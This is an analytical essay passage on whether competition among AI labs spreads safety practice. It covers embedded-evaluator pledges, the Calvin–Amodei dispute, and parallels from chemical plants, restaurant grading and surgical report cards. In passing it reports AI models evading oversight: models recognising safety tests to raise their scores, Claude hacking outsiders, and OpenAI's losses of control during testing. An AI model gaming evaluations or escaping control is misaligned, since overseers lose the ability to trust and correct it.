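In one case in the table, Anthropic clearly influenced OpenAI. Altman responded to Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators within about a day. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that he called the arrangement a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Altman mentioned Amodei by name. The timing also suggests influence, since if the two companies had picked their days independently within the same year, the chance of their falling no more than a day apart would be about half of one per cent.

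OpenAI's next steps give the theory less support. On 29 September, it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The summary above one article on the day's events was "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, it presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they plainly fall short of employee-level access.

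The terms support this. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will use selected models, training records and monitoring data to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR's first task covers a single training run, although it is OpenAI's largest of its kind and METR can choose what to investigate within it. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which raises doubts about Goodfire's independence as an assessor. The fourth assessor is Transluce.

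Apollo's right to publish is also limited. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how much any removal or refusal weakens its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

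OpenAI did more than Anthropic in one respect, because it invited four organisations with different skills where Anthropic had started with one. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. A company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to back a law that made its promise binding.

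Rivalry probably produced the pledge but had much less influence on the details. Altman's promise required no immediate action and got attention in the same news cycle as Amodei's. Giving outsiders free access to the company is much harder, and by November fewer people were paying attention. A candidate choosing between two job offers will probably hear that both companies have embedded evaluators, but not that one set a four-month limit.

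Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also responded, posting "Dario is right" and proposing that the big American companies and several Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Amodei himself wanted the US government to grant a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety together, and Altman told Fortune that the industry had to put egos and competition aside, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Amodei is the best-known advocate of a race to the top, and he would not need the exemption if that race worked well enough by itself. Europe has no such exemption. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting them to individual companies in 2004, and that its only lenient rule for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

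### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The most public test of the claim that rivalry over safety spreads better practice was an argument in October 2026 about Anthropic's record. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft was a working attempt to turn the company's published proposals into legislative text, and promised to change the part that would override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) includes Cimino's full statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

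Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode, wrote on 19 October that this was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, and listed nine things that made it hard to tell what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The table uses Mowshowitz's versions of both lists, and entries in the same row are unrelated.

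| Calvin: departures from caution | Amodei: costly choices for safety |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Support for California's SB 53 |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Very strict biological filters |
| Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Holding back Mythos |
| Heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on AI policy |
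| Version 3 of its policy, without the unilateral promises to slow or stop | A clash with the US Department of War |
| Being first to write a weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal use of models | Support for export controls |
| A letter to Congress, later retracted in part, that blamed a faulty set-up when Claude hacked outsiders | Not selling to companies based in China |
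| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Detailed risk reports and system cards |
| The draft bill | Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Amodei did not dispute most of Calvin's facts. He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his appeal for a slower pace, and defended the two about frameworks as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but did not release one generally until June, a delay that Amodei thinks "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

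Both lists are fair within their limits, but they can't be added up because Calvin and Amodei disagree about what the first four items mean. Calvin sees them as signs that Anthropic is racing, while Amodei sees the spending as part of the safety plan, because staying at the frontier takes chips and computing power. Anyone who doubts that rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards has no reason to accept Amodei's view, since without that copying the spending only helps Anthropic race.

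Of the eighteen items, four on Calvin's side concern rivals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals might not pause. OpenAI wrote a separate compliance document after Anthropic did, so that practice may have spread, although both companies were responding to new laws. The remark about second place concerns rank, and the draft bill would have set the rules for everyone.

Of Amodei's examples, SB 53 and the policy essay concern rules for the whole industry, while the two about China concern slowing foreign competitors or denying them a product. Holding back Mythos gave rivals time to catch up. Amodei describes competitors' reactions only to the biological filters, and he says they sometimes use the filters' strictness as a sales argument against Anthropic.

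The list includes no case of a rival adopting a practice because Anthropic did. It is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't test the theory's other claim, that rivals will follow. SB 53 is the item that most clearly changed competitors' conduct, and it did so by law. Anthropic endorsed that bill because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". A year later, it was showing Congress a draft that would have overridden much of what states could do.

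The exchange did affect Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" as on the defensive. A developer without that reputation could probably have circulated a weak bill with little criticism. Anthropic had to promise revisions within days, and its chief executive publicly conceded three points. But the pressure came from advocates and journalists who held the company to its reputation, and no competitor had to do anything.

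### Safety as a selling point

A race to the top on safety depends on companies advertising their safety practices, because recruits and customers can't reward practices they haven't heard of. This marketing is a problem when nobody can check the claims, or when a company warns of danger mainly to hurt others.

There are fewer documented cases of rivalry affecting safety practice than the general suspicion would suggest. Amodei's request to new recruits uses a safety practice to compete for staff, which is fairly benign. Competition can also favor weaker safeguards. Biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are, so a competitor can offer a laboratory fewer refusals and describe this as better service. If such customers matter enough, companies with looser filters will gain business.

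In October 2026 Anthropic warned that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The public had good reason to want this information, but the warning also served Anthropic's interests, since the company supports export controls and had just spent months holding back its own model. Rivals have made accusations like this for some time. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for espionage, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused people of scaring the public with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was publishing open models. Since both sides have motives, outsiders can seldom settle these disputes by examining them, and do better to ask whether the reported danger is real.

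OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated on safety when they could have competed on it. In 2025 they tested each other's models and published the results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's reason, that no single team can explore every useful way of designing such tests. One of the findings was unfavorable to Anthropic, since it rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than a Claude model.

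### Chemical plants

AI developers have had public safety frameworks for only about three years, and there is no agreed count of the harm these frameworks are meant to prevent. Some older industries tried public promises and public rankings while someone measured the outcome.

The chemical industry offers the closest parallel to the frameworks. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry's reputation collapsed. At the end of the decade the American trade association started Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. Members had to sign up, but the association did not require outside inspection and had no explicit penalties for members that did not follow the codes.

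King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used a federal register of toxic emissions to assess the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They followed some 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size and type. Members of the programme did not improve faster than other companies, and if anything improved more slowly. The programme had also attracted relatively dirty companies, which had the most to gain from a good reputation.

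Companies that join such a scheme differ from those that stay out, so the comparison could mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this and got a worse result, with members' plants emitting about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent.

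Both findings depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined. If the findings are right, one simple explanation is that companies kept the promises that protected themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent a breach that would soon embarrass it, and less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

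The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which suggests it had also come to doubt the honour system.

### Restaurants

In January 1998, after a television report on filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter-grade cards to display in their windows. The county already inspected restaurants, but the cards let customers see the results from the street.

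Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that customers started to care about them. A restaurant's revenue rose by about 5.7 per cent with an A grade and fell by about 1 per cent with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness dropped by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. For years this was the standard example of a ranking that worked, and it is the result that believers in a race to the top would hope for.

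The most important result, that restaurant grade cards reduced illness, did not hold up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the cards appeared. Illness fell afterwards because the outbreak ended. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading produces the same "effect".

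The rise in scores is harder to dismiss, but it may partly reflect more lenient inspectors. Ho argued in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that grades drift upwards, to the point where nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. An inspector who takes a point off a restaurant with 90 takes away its A and has to argue with the owner. The graders of AI companies face a milder version of this pressure when they need a company's cooperation to do their work.

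### Heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. These report cards measured the outcome patients care about most, and they should have been much harder to game than a policy document.

Surgeons could still improve their figures by operating on healthier people, because the adjustment missed things that a doctor could see. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tests for this using the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing the two states with the rest of the country. It covers everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before,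 with previous hospital bills about 4 to 5 per cent lower. Hospitals did more operations, spent more money and got worse results overall, especially for the sickest patients.

Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions. Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 per cent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally. They found no sign that elderly patients had lost access to surgery. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004), Cutler, Huckman and Landrum found that New York hospitals identified as having high death rates lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the first year, and that their results then improved. Dranove and colleagues had limited their conclusion to the short run.

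*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) has the finding most relevant to rivalry. Surgeons in Pennsylvania improved when they learned something new from report cards about how they compared with their peers, even where this would not affect how many patients they got. That response was about four times as large as their response to profit. Amodei's theory relies mostly on recruits and customers, but researchers at AI companies also read each other's system cards, and professional pride may cause some of the improvement that he credits to the market.

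### Inspectors, penalties and measures that are hard to game

None of the three schemes fully succeeded, but the one with neither outside inspection nor penalties did worst on the public harm it was meant to reduce. The hospitals improved where poor ratings came with fewer patients.

Outside inspection of AI is patchy. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it without asking the developer, as Gray Swan does, which is closer to an unannounced health inspection than anything the chemical industry had. Inspectors need an invitation to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo would like to do those earlier inspections itself, but it is right about the timing. Access is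 only a first step, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

Penalties are weaker. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include a duty to fix what the testers find and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. California and the EU can now impose fines, but neither has a general rule that blocks a release after a failed outside test. Badly rated hospitals lost a tenth of their patients, but nobody has measured whether customers leave a developer that gets an F from the Future of Life Institute.

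The hardest part of the hospital example to copy is its measure of performance. Even deaths in surgery are a noisy guide to skill. If an average surgeon loses 3 patients in 100, nearly one in five average surgeons will lose 5 or more in a given hundred by chance. New York could still use death rates because its surgeons together do thousands of these operations a year. The catastrophes covered by the AI frameworks have not happened, so careful and careless developers all have the same count of zero. Rankings therefore have to use substitutes, such as the text of a policy or a model's refusal rate in a test, which companies can improve without improving safety. A model that recognises a safety test can even raise its score without anyone at the company intending it.

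Near misses are the best available substitute, because they happen often enough to count and resemble the harm people fear. OpenAI, for example, admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. Such counts would be a poor basis for ranking developers today, because only OpenAI's has come out, and only because California demanded it. Restaurant hygiene grades avoided that problem because the county inspected every restaurant by the same rules, whether or not the owner wanted to know the result.
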